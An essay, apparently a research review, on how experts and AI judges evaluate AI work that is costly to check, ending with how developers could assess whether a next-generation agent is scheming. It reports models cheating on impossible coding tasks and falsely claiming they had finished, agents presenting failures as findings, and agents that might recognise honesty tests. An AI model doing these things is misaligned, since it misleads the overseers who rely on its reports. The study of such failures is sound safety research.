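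Other errors look more like a difference in standards. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more practical or more novel. A model's judgments of importance correlated strongly with its own preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but weakly with the labels (0.07 to 0.23). Its judgments of novelty correlated with the labels (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with its own preferences. The models could apparently recognise novelty, which the raters rewarded, but gave it little weight, and a funder might reasonably agree with either the models or the raters.

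There are also reasons to doubt the labels. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so nobody knows whether the preferred ones would have produced better research. All ten raters came through two organisations in the same small field, the MATS fellowship and the research centre Constellation, and may share the field's fashions. AI graders had also selected the proposals before any person saw them, and had probably already dropped the drafts that a model could tell were weak. The remaining differences may be mostly ones that models don't notice, so a test built this way could make models look worse than they would on unselected proposals.

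Results on other benchmarks don't suggest that the models lack research judgment altogether. Opus 5, which scored 51% on TASTE, needed less computing time than the best human experts on TasteVal. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 48% on TASTE, led Taste-Bench. TasteVal and Taste-Bench score choices by their results, but they cover narrower decisions than TASTE does. The low TASTE scores are good evidence that these models can't yet replace TASTE's raters, but much weaker evidence that the models' choices would lead to worse research.

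A direct test would be to carry out both proposals in a sample of pairs. Each project is meant to take two people four months, so 20 pairs would take about 27 person-years. Someone would then have to judge which results were better, and might face the same disagreements.

### Scores, comparisons and narrower questions

Baig and colleagues derived preferences from numerical scores. An evaluator could instead ask experts to compare two pieces of work directly, or to fill in a rubric. Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested both methods with the same practising lawyers, who gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences on AI responses to 30 real legal tasks. The researchers had generated the responses at three quality levels, so they could check which method recovered the intended order.

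The preferences had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with it, compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores. With three responses, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so an average of 0.908 probably means that the preferences gave the exact order in at least four cases out of five. The comparisons also took less than half as much of the lawyers' time as the rubric scoring, and the same pattern appeared when AI models did the grading.

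This may be because a rubric can miss what matters most. Two contracts might each satisfy nine of ten criteria, but one might lack the clause that protects the client, and a lawyer comparing them would see that at once. The result shows that comparisons detect differences the researchers built in, but not how well comparisons work on responses of nearly equal quality, or whether lawyers' preferences predict which contract would hold up in court.

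Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, found much weaker results with long research answers. Experts ranked six AI systems' reports on computer science questions, three reports at a time, and spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set. When two experts compared the same pair of reports, either choosing a winner or calling a tie, they agreed 55% of the time. These experts spent longer per item than the TASTE raters, so more reading time doesn't guarantee agreement. Agreement was higher when the analysis covered only three systems of clearly different quality. Clear differences in quality may also explain some of JudgmentBench's success.

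Much of the disagreement seems to have come from the experts applying different standards. When they also rated specific aspects of each report, one expert's overall preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's depended more on whether the cited sources supported the claims. Preferences show which report someone liked but not why, so Hwang and colleagues recommend using them to compare whole systems, not to evaluate single answers or particular criteria.

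Expert verdicts can be enough to compare systems even when each verdict is unreliable. If experts prefer system A's report on 60% of questions, any one verdict is a poor guide, but a majority of 101 independent verdicts will favour A about 98% of the time. A funder could rely on that majority to choose between two models, but to choose between two proposals she needs the individual verdict to be right.

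To evaluate one aspect of a report, it helps to ask experts about that aspect rather than only which report they prefer overall. Hwang and colleagues compared experts' judgments with the scores of an AI judge that measured how much of the necessary content each report covered. The scores matched the experts' overall preferences on 25% of pairs and their ratings of coverage on 58%.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) narrowed the question further in *SoundnessBench*, asking only whether a proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis. They extracted the study plans, without the results, from 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They labelled a plan sound if reviewers had given its paper a high soundness score and unsound if the score was low, and left out papers with middling scores or divided reviewers.

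The reviewers had seen the results, which might have influenced them. As a check, 12 researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plans alone, with one researcher per proposal. The published rates imply that their verdicts matched the reviewers' labels on about 260 proposals, or 80%, which gives a kappa of about 0.53. The two NeurIPS committees reached 0.33, but they also had to decide on the borderline papers.

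With an ordinary prompt, 12 AI models approved an average of 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones. When told to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved 36% of the sound proposals and 20% of the unsound ones. If half the proposals had been sound, the models would have been right 59% of the time under the first prompt and 58% under the second. On average, the strict prompt made the models approve proposals less often but didn't make them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

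The models did detect blatant errors. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

A narrower question can produce better labels, but it leaves out more of what the funder wants to know. An experiment can be sound but not worth doing, so she could use a soundness test to screen proposals, but she would still have to choose among those that passed.

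### Scoring experts against one another

Better questions don't help if experts answer carelessly, or say what they think will impress their colleagues. Normally an evaluator could reward the ones who turn out to be right, but here she has no outcome to compare them with. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Dražen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers without one. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score for giving answer k is

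log(xₖ / yₖ)

where xₖ is the share of experts who gave that answer and yₖ is the geometric average of the predicted shares. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Experts earn a second score for predicting the shares accurately.

Suppose a large group of researchers compares proposal A, on an unfashionable topic, with proposal B. Everyone starts out believing that either 40% or 10% of the group will prefer A, and considers the two equally likely. A researcher who finds that she prefers A has a reason to think A is more popular than she had assumed. By Bayes' rule, she now gives the 40% figure a probability of 0.8, so she predicts that

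0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%

of the group will choose A. Someone who prefers B gives the 40% figure a probability of only 0.4, and predicts 22%.

If the true share is 40%, the geometric average of the predictions is about 26%. Answering A then earns log(0.40/0.262) = 0.42. The same calculation gives the other scores:

| | Score for answering A | Score for answering B |
|---|---|---|
| If 40% prefer A | 0.42 | −0.20 |
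| If 10% prefer A | −0.83 | 0.16 |
| Average expected by someone who prefers A | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Average expected by someone who prefers B | −0.33 | 0.02 |

Both kinds of researcher expect to do better by answering honestly, even though those who prefer A know they are probably in the minority. Simply paying people to match the majority would push those who prefer A to answer B. Prelec's proof assumes that the group is large, that its members start with the same beliefs, and that the others also answer honestly. It wouldn't apply to TASTE, where only four people rated each proposal and one person's answer moved the share by 25 percentage points.

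The same idea can sometimes correct a majority. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes, so "no" is more common than predicted. This works only because some people know the right answer.

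If nobody does, the scores can't reveal it. Suppose the researchers who preferred A did so because it was confidently written, and A's experiment would have failed. The shares and predictions would be the same, so every score in the table would be too. If all the researchers chose the worse proposal and expected everyone else to, the actual and predicted shares would both be 100%. Everyone would score log(1) = 0, as they would if they had all been right.

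*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger et al., 2021) describes a simpler method for forecasts, which scores a group of forecasters by how close they come to the median forecast of another skilled group. If the groups have similar evidence and can't communicate, a forecaster's best guess about the other group's answer is usually her own best estimate of the truth. On questions that later resolved, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on the outcomes. The paper also applies the method to the effects of COVID-19 policies, where nobody could observe what every alternative would have done.

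Suppose two groups read the same flawed study and both give an event a 60% chance, when the evidence really supports 20%. Both get perfect scores. If one member notices the flaw and expects the other group to miss it, she expects a penalty of (0.2 − 0.6)² = 0.16 for reporting 20% and no penalty for reporting 60%. The one forecaster who could have corrected the error therefore has no incentive to report her honest estimate.

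## What can be done when checking costs as much as doing the work?

Even experts who answer honestly and agree on what good work looks like need time to check it. Suppose a funder asks a model to review the published evidence on a malaria vaccine. Each claim in the review is either accurate or not, and the studies needed to check it are available. But to confirm every claim, a specialist has to find and read those studies, which is most of the work of writing the review herself.

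### Sudokus, long sums and essays

Jason Wei calls the difference between the effort of solving a task and the effort of checking a solution "asymmetry of verification". *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives examples of tasks that are harder to check than to solve and of tasks that are easier to check. A sudoku takes a lot of trial and error to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits. Engineers need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but an ordinary user can quickly tell whether it works.

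Some tasks take about as long to check as to do. To check the sum of two 900-digit numbers, you more or less have to add them again. Following someone else's data-processing program line by line can take as long as writing a new one. An essay can take even longer to fact-check than to write, and for cases like this Wei quotes Brandolini's law, which holds that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it.

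How much easier it is to check work than to do it depends on which faults matter. A user can see that a website's photos load, but only a specialist who reads the code can tell whether the site stores passwords safely.

Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, holds that evaluation is generally easier than generation. Sports fans can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can choose a phone they couldn't build. Leike thinks this is also true of academic research, but Wei lists many scientific hypotheses as harder to check than to come up with. They may both be right, because a hypothesis takes a minute to state, while a finished paper includes data and arguments that a reader can examine.

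### 800 hours for every model

An evaluator can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. Wei's examples are the answer key to a mathematics competition and the test cases on LeetCode, a site where programmers practise. Reading a stranger's code is tedious, but a good set of tests checks it in seconds. Preparation helps only partly with some tasks. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, an evaluator can check most answers against a list of famous ones, but someone still has to look up an obscure name.

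When nobody can write the answers in advance, experts have to grade every output from scratch. If a test produces 100 outputs and each takes an expert eight hours to check, testing one model takes 800 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time work. The next model produces 100 different outputs, so testing it takes another 800 hours. Suppose the evaluator could instead write 100 questions with definite answers, spending 40 hours on each. The table gives the total expert hours for both approaches, ignoring the little time it takes to grade with the answer key.

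| Models tested | Reusable answer key | Grading every output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 800 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 16,000 |

A developer who wanted to test a new version every week would need 20 full-time experts to grade the outputs. That assumes one expert grades each output, and three would be safer because reviewers often disagree.

An answer key is worth its cost only while the test can still distinguish between models. Epoch AI estimates that GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks, took hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars to make. Models matched the human baseline shortly after the benchmark was released.

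A good example of the finished work helps less than an answer key. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation, all of which paid professionals have already completed. Human evaluators still have to compare each AI deliverable with the professional's, because two good house designs can look completely different. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5's work was at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out.

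Epoch AI has run a similar test on its own work. In the Epoch Automation Reports, it gives models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judges the results by the standards it sets for human employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The first round covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so there were at least 66 pieces of work to evaluate. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the rubric items on average.

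Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this takes more work than most standard benchmarks, and the work soon has to be repeated. Within a month, Hong (2026) had tested another set of six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of them met the employee standard either.

### Specialists who miss planted errors

The 800 hours would be easier to justify if they produced reliable verdicts. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably experts check long research reports written by AI systems. They recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. Each specialist proposed six research questions in an area where they had published, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking. The specialists judged whether the scientific literature supported each of about 40 claims per report.

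A quarter of the items were hidden test claims with known answers. The researchers made most of these by taking a real sentence from a report and planting an error, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping an important qualification. The rest were narrow statements that matched their cited sources. The specialists knew that the work contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

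Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, or about 87 of 143. Since 120 of those claims contained planted errors, someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%. Depending on how many of the 23 sound claims the specialists judged correctly, they missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 errors. They would probably do better on ordinary claims, which contain fewer errors, but the main purpose of a check is to catch errors.

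The benchmark covers 944 claims from 20 reports and took more than 400 expert-hours to build, or at least 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, checking a report with 300 claims would take about 125 hours.

### Graders who had already done the work

Grading whole research projects takes longer still. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that isn't yet public, and the paper's own authors then review what the agent produces. These graders have a head start because they have already spent months on the same question.

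They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when a model's data has changed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing power for experiments. They handled all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small datasets, and presented the negative results as findings.

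The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale where 6 is a strong accept. One reviewer called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had concluded that no signal could work after trying a few without success. Both reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, but Kirgis and colleagues consider the poor quality unambiguous.

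These reviews took days, while the original research took months, which supports Leike's view that research is easier to evaluate than to produce. But the reviewers could work that fast partly because they had already done the research. Even so, the study covered only two papers, because each one needed experts on its exact question. Bad papers may also be easier to judge, since a reviewer can reject a paper after finding one fatal flaw but has to be satisfied that there are none before accepting it.

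### When the key is wrong

When experts write answers in advance, their mistakes go into the key, as happened with FrontierMath. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Physicists usually write such answers as formulas, which can take many equivalent forms. The researchers gave values for all the quantities, so that each answer became a number or a list of numbers that would be hard to guess. This avoided the need for an AI judge to decide whether two formulas were equivalent, which would have introduced another source of error.

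GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but when the researchers took those problems back to the physicists who had contributed them, in every case the human solution contained a subtle error and the model's answer was correct. The researchers also found two questions that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, and changed the key to allow for the different choices.

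The physicists found these errors because a strong model's answers differed from the key. A weaker model would have gotten many of the same problems wrong, and there would have been little reason to suspect the key. Errors in answer keys seem common. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, it verified one, judged three flawed, and didn't have enough information to judge the other four.

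Even a perfect answer key covers only part of the work. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist starts a concrete calculation only after choosing a theory and finding a good question to ask about it. In their experience, current agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original one proves too hard.

### Proofs that check themselves

Lean checks every step of a formal proof, so the proof's length hardly matters to reviewers. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) describes an extreme case, an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of elementary particles. The written version is 1,147 pages long. OpenAI had not released it by mid-November, but physicists appointed by the company had affirmed the Lean version.

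People checking a formal proof still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, as Thomas Bloom did for the Erdős conjectures. A small mistake can make a deep problem trivial. The twin prime conjecture says that for every number N there is a prime p such that p is greater than N and p + 2 is also prime. Suppose someone mistakenly writes the condition on p as "if p is greater than N, then p + 2 is also prime". The prime 3 now works for every N. When N is 3 or more, 3 isn't greater than N, so the condition holds automatically, and when N is smaller, it holds because 3 + 2 = 5 is prime. Lean would accept a very short proof of this statement, but the proof wouldn't establish the twin prime conjecture.

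Reading a theorem's statement is far less work than reading a thousand pages of proof, but the reader has to understand the subject. For a problem from physics, physicists also have to agree that the definitions in the statement capture what they mean by a quantum field theory. Most work that calls for judgment can't be checked this way, because nobody knows how to write a claim like "this is a sensible research plan" as a theorem.

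### Splitting the work with rubrics

With a rubric, different people can check different criteria. A statistician can check the sample size while a doctor checks the dosage. Eight one-hour checks still take eight hours in total, but the evaluator can save time by doing the quick checks first and stopping when an output fails. For example, both papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which anyone could have noticed in a minute. If half of all outputs fail a 15-minute check and the full set of checks takes eight hours, the average output takes 0.25 + 0.5 × 7.75 ≈ 4.1 hours, and grading 100 of them takes about 410 hours instead of 800.

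Stopping early identifies unacceptable outputs but doesn't measure how good they are in other respects. An average score over all the items can mislead too, because some items are harder than others. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% may come mostly from the easy ones. Every piece of work in their test would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it.

Some faults are also easy to miss when a grader checks each item separately, which may have hurt the rubrics in Snorkel AI's experiment with lawyers. In one of the Epoch tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader with separate items for "ran the experiment" and "reported a clear finding" might tick both, because she has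 to connect the output limit with the failures to see the mistake.

### How many outputs to audit

An evaluator who can't afford to check everything can check a random sample. If a fraction p of outputs contains a fault, the chance that at least one faulty output turns up in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault appears in 5% of outputs, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding it. If it appears in 0.1%, reaching the same chance takes about 3,000 checks. At eight hours per check, that is 472 hours for the more common fault and 24,000 for the rarer one, or more than eleven years of full-time work for one expert. Audits therefore work reasonably well for catching common faults but very poorly for rare ones. A rare fault may be tolerable in literature reviews, but less so in instructions for treating patients.

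The formula assumes that the expert recognises every fault she meets. If she notices only 60% of them, a fault in 5% of outputs is as hard to find as one in 3%, and she needs 99 checks. If she never notices that kind of fault, more checks won't help.

Finding a fault is also easier than measuring how common it is. Suppose an evaluator audits 59 outputs from each of two models, and about half of each model's outputs are acceptable. Each estimated pass rate has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so she couldn't reliably distinguish a model that passes 50% of the time from one that passes 60%.

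She will find more faults if she looks where they are likely. Huang and colleagues did this by concentrating on important and risky claims. The error rate in such a sample doesn't apply to the whole report, though, so she may want a second, random sample to estimate how good the report is overall.

### AI judges and the experts who correct them

AI judges may make checking cheaper. Huang and colleagues built one that plans its own searches, reads the papers it finds and decides whether they support a claim. Using GPT-4.1, it agreed with their final labels on 83.4% of claims and cost $1.16 per claim. When it checked claims in groups of ten, the cost fell to $0.21 per claim and agreement fell to 76.3%. The best older fact-checking program, which looks mainly at short snippets from search results, agreed on 58.5%.

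The judge's score may be inflated, because versions of the same judge helped produce the labels. After the specialists' first attempt, the researchers ran three rounds in which an AI checker could challenge a label by submitting written evidence. A specialist compared the evidence with the existing explanation and decided whether to change the verdict. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9% as the checkers improved. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* attributes the gain to the change in the specialists' role. When settling a dispute, they could compare two cases instead of having to find the evidence themselves before judging it.

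In the first of these rounds, the specialists and the checker disagreed about 63 of the hidden claims. The specialists had originally been right about 23 of these, and after seeing the checker's evidence they were right about 51. If they had accepted the checker's verdict every time, they would have been right about 40, so they were doing more than deferring to it. On another 16 claims both were wrong, and none of those labels changed, because the process reopens a claim only when the two disagree.

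The three rounds together took about half as much expert time as the first attempt. The specialists didn't have to settle every dispute, either. When the researchers simulated settling a random three quarters of the disputes in each round, the final accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.2% when only a quarter were settled.

An evaluator can also use a small audit to correct an AI judge's scores. Suppose the judge passes 70 of 100 outputs. Experts regrade a random 20 and pass 11, while the judge had passed 14 of the same 20. The judge's pass rate on this sample was 15 points too high, so the corrected rate for all 100 is 55%. The audit takes 160 expert hours instead of 800. How much the judge helps depends on how often it agrees with the experts. If they disagree on five of the 20 outputs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about ten points, which is no better than using the experts'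 20 grades alone. In an audit where they disagreed on only one, the standard error would be between four and five points.

A judge is harder to evaluate when all the work is bad. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues sent their drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but it mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The AI reviewer's verdicts matched those of the human authors, who also rejected both papers, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that a program that rejected everything would have had the same record. The study would have needed some good papers to test whether the reviewer could recognise good research.

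### Testing an aid to checking

Leike hopes that AI critics can help people check work they couldn't check alone. Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but if a critic names the line and gives an input that makes the program fail, a programmer can quickly confirm the bug. He would use such assistants to help people train and evaluate more capable ones, and so on. A mistake at one level could mislead people at the next, and Leike says he doesn't know how they would tell when to trust the assistant.

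Before relying on a critic, an evaluator needs to know whether it helps. Leike says the test should use real-world tasks, so that the result is meaningful. The tasks should also be too hard for people to judge unaided, so that the critic has room to help, and they should have known answers, so that the evaluator can tell whether people judged better with the critic. These requirements are hard to meet together, because real tasks that people can't judge unaided don't normally come with known answers.

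He gets around this by planting flaws, as other researchers have since done in grant proposals. Suppose an evaluator has 200 contracts of unknown quality that a model wrote for real clients. She plants a subtle flaw in 100 of them, shuffles all 200, and gives each contract to a lawyer, who sees only that version. Half the lawyers, chosen at random, also see an AI critique. If the lawyers with critiques find 30 of their 50 planted flaws and the others find 20 of theirs, the critiques helped. She can conclude this without knowing whether any of the original contracts was sound.

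Leike and his colleagues tested whether AI critiques help people find flaws in summaries of texts. People who saw the critiques found more flaws in AI summaries, in human summaries, and in human summaries where people had planted a flaw. Leike described the effect as still fairly subtle and conceded that the planted flaws weren't necessarily hard to find.

Planting harder flaws brings other difficulties. If a person plants them, she may not think of the mistakes a model would make. If a model plants them, an AI critic may recognise them as that model's work, and help much less with natural mistakes. A member of Leike's audience pointed out that a checker might detect that someone had altered the text without understanding what was wrong with it. Huang and colleagues also used planted errors for their hidden claims, and based them on a list of mistakes that models had really made, which reduced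 the risk of overlooking the kinds of mistakes models make.

False alarms are also hard to count, because a lawyer who objects to a clause in an unaltered contract may be wrong or may have found a flaw that the evaluator didn't know about. And a planted flaw has to be one that everyone would call a flaw. An evaluator can swap two numbers in a research plan, but she can't reliably make the plan's direction less promising unless she already knows what makes a direction promising.

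Leike also discusses "sandwiching", in which non-experts do a task with an AI assistant and the evaluator compares their answers with those of experts. The evaluator learns more from this than from planted flaws, because it tests the whole judgment. But it requires experts the evaluator can trust, so it works only for tasks that someone can already judge without the assistant.

### Letting two models argue

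In a debate, two models argue for opposite verdicts and a person decides who won. A member of Leike's audience said that when he couldn't follow what physicists told him about quantum gravity, he tried to get two of them to argue with each other.

Debate can save a lot of checking if the argument narrows to one small point. Suppose one model defends the review of the malaria vaccine and another attacks it. The attacker objects that the review credits the vaccine with preventing deaths, when the trial it cites measured only infections. The defender replies that a second trial, also cited, measured deaths. The specialist then only has to check whether the second trial did measure deaths. If the review has 300 claims, this takes her perhaps 25 minutes, compared with 125 hours to check them all.

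This works only if the attacker finds the most serious fault and the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. The challenges in the study by Huang and colleagues resemble a debate with a single exchange, and they give some support for the second assumption. In the first round, the specialists resisted 19 of the 23 challenges in which the checker argued for the wrong verdict. The first assumption failed for the 16 claims that both sides got wrong, because there was nothing to argue about.

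Some disputes can't be narrowed down to one page that the specialist can check. The attacker may complain that the review gives too much weight to small trials. To judge that, the specialist would have to read most of the trials, and another specialist might decide differently. A fluent debater could also persuade the specialist without being right.

### Budget or principle?

If people can do a task and it has one right answer, an evaluator with no better way to check an answer can pay someone to do the task again without seeing the first answer. If both people get the same 15-digit number, they are probably both right, and if not, the evaluator can pay a third person. Checking a calculation therefore never has to cost much more than doing it a few more times.

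Expert checking may still be unaffordable. An expert who charges $100 an hour and spends eight hours checking a calculation costs $800, while GPT-6 Astra produced its answers for under $3 each. The ratio between these costs will probably grow. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites a finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. Experts aren't getting cheaper, and more funding can't quickly increase their number.

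Repeating the work is less useful for open-ended tasks. If the funder commissions a second review of the malaria vaccine, it will cite different studies and stress different points, and both reviews may be good. She can pay to check each factual claim in them, but experts will still disagree about which review shows better judgment, and a larger budget doesn't resolve that disagreement.

Spending more on checking doesn't solve the problem when no expert can do the task and no one can tell whether the available checks work, because it buys more opinions but no way to know which to trust. Formal proofs avoid this problem because a person can rely on the proof checker Lean to verify a proof they could never have found. No equivalent of Lean exists for a research strategy that no human could have devised, so evaluators would have to rely on AI critics that they had tested only on easier work.

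## What remains when the outcome cannot safely be observed?

People who rely on a poor critic usually discover its mistakes eventually. If the critic misses a wrong claim about the malaria vaccine, another specialist may notice it next year, and the funder can correct the review. A company deciding whether a very capable AI system is safe to deploy may not get the chance to correct a mistake. The most direct test is to deploy the system and watch what it does, but if the system is dangerous, the test causes the harm.

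In a comment on *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a reader cites the first atomic bomb test. Physicists calculated beforehand whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. US Army officers had to take their word for it, and the only direct way to check the answer was to set off the bomb.

### Direct feedback and safe feedback

The post describes a trade-off between how directly a test measures an outcome and how safe the test is.

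| Question | Direct but risky test | Safer test | What the safer test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a new drug help patients? | Give it to patients | Try it on cells in a dish | Effects on the rest of the body |
| Does a trading system make money? | Let it trade real money | Let it trade pretend money | The effect of its own trades on prices |
| Is a very capable AI system safe to deploy? | Deploy it where it could do serious harm | Watch it in a closed test environment | Behaviour that appears only outside the test |

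In many fields people can approach the direct test in steps. Someone training an AI system to make money could start with a virtual trading account, move to a real one, and finally tell the system to raise a company's value by any legal means. The risk grows at each step, but even at the last one a reckless company could make several mistakes and carry on. Research on making AI more capable has similar feedback. It may be hard to tell whether an idea is good, but good ideas eventually improve benchmark scores.

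Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue their intended goals, may have no such steps near the end. Nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human), watch the catastrophe, and then adjust its training. A developer could instead reward research that looks good to human evaluators. Their approval is safe to measure, but they may approve research that is flawed.

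### How careful research could still mislead

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan for automating this research. A developer uses its current system, Agent N, alongside human researchers to study the next one, Agent N+1. Together they estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. The plan's supporters hope that if each step is small, every agent will be able to do the research its successor requires.

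Bowkis and colleagues worry about a safety assessment that convinces everyone and is wrong. They assume that the agents doing the research are not sabotaging it. They set aside the case where nobody finds a way to make the next agent safe, because the developer would then know it had failed. Their argument has four premises.

When researchers can't safely observe the outcome, they start with proxies such as honesty tests, probes of the system's internal computations, and experiments on weaker models. Then they have to judge how much the results reveal about the system they care about. An agent might answer 1,000 honesty questions truthfully because it is honest, or because it has recognised that it is being tested.

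The next premise is that people make systematic mistakes in judgments of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues cite the history of science, in which whole fields have held on to bad ideas. Physics usually recovered because later experiments exposed the mistakes. Psychology, whose hypotheses are harder to verify, has recovered less reliably. With an advanced AI system, the observation that exposes the mistake might be the catastrophe itself. This history suggests that agreement among experts is weak protection on its own, although it doesn't show how often they would misjudge AI safety.

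The third premise is that training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 papers, of which 80 contain an obvious error and 20 a subtle one. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they reject 74 papers and miss 26 flawed ones. Training on their verdicts then cuts the obvious errors to 10, but the subtle ones rise to 30 because reviewers rarely catch them.

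| | Flawed papers rejected | Flawed papers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74 | 26 |
| After training | 12 | 28 |

The reviewers would see a large improvement, even though slightly more flawed papers now get through. Because the numbers are invented, the example shows only that such a result is possible. If the number of subtle errors had stayed at 20, the reviewers would have missed 19 flawed papers, and the training would have helped.

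Human researchers also want approval, but Bowkis and colleagues expect training to select for it more strongly. They add that AI systems may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test in a file called scheming_test.py, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and, in 29% of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. This behavior was easy to catch because the testers knew the tasks were impossible. The figures don't show how often models mislead people about work that nobody can check.

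### Ten studies and one assumption

The last premise is that the pieces of evidence are correlated. Suppose ten studies each conclude that Agent N+1 is safe, and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. At least one of them is probably wrong, but the chance that all ten are wrong is

0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion

Now suppose the ten studies are otherwise sound but all rest on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, all ten are wrong, so the chance that they are all wrong is 10%, and adding a hundred more studies based on the same assumption would not change that. Adding one study that avoids the assumption, with its own independent 10% chance of being wrong, would lower the chance that every study is wrong to 1%.

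A developer who knows about the assumption can report a 10% risk and decide not to deploy. The danger is that a developer will overlook the assumption and report a risk of one in 10 billion.

Bowkis and colleagues give three sources of correlation. Agents may share weights and training data, human reviewers may share biases, and studies may share methods and assumptions. Checking studies in pairs can miss correlation among three or more. Suppose three studies each have a 50% chance of being wrong, and either exactly one or all three are wrong, with the four possible combinations equally likely. Any two of the studies are independent, so someone who checked only pairs would calculate a one-in-eight chance that all three are wrong. The true chance is one in four.

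The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable.

Basing the assessment on a few key studies simplifies the problem, but a person or an agent then has to judge which studies are key. Debate between models is best suited to claims that follow from one another by logical steps, whereas a safety assessment combines probabilities whose errors are correlated. Engineers who assess dangerous equipment have proposed using Bayesian belief networks, which map how one uncertainty depends on another. These networks can represent a shared assumption only if someone has noticed it.

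### How similar is safety research to ordinary science?

Carlsmith is more optimistic, because he thinks much of the necessary research resembles biology or physics, which people evaluate fairly well. He attributes the success of such fields to frequent experiments and to formal methods such as mathematics. Fields where these are hard to use do worse. Economists often can't run controlled experiments, for example, and neuroscientists have limited access to the brain.

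By that standard, experimental safety research is in a strong position. Researchers can read every number inside a model, change any of them, and run experiments at the speed of a computer. Carlsmith gives the example of a study in which language models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways too. Anyone who doubts the result can check it by training another model.

He also expects commercial pressure to help. Companies want AI systems to design products and search for cancer treatments, and this work is also hard to evaluate, so they have reason to pay for better ways to evaluate it. *AI Safety Isn’t So Unique* likewise argues that safety research is not drastically different from research in other fields, although it says there is a big risk that AI capabilities research will be much easier to automate.

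Carlsmith's immediate goal is also more modest than evaluating a superintelligence. He wants AI systems that do safety research as well as the best human experts, and people already judge work at that level. But they usually know that a colleague is trying to do the work well, and they may know much less about an AI system's aims.

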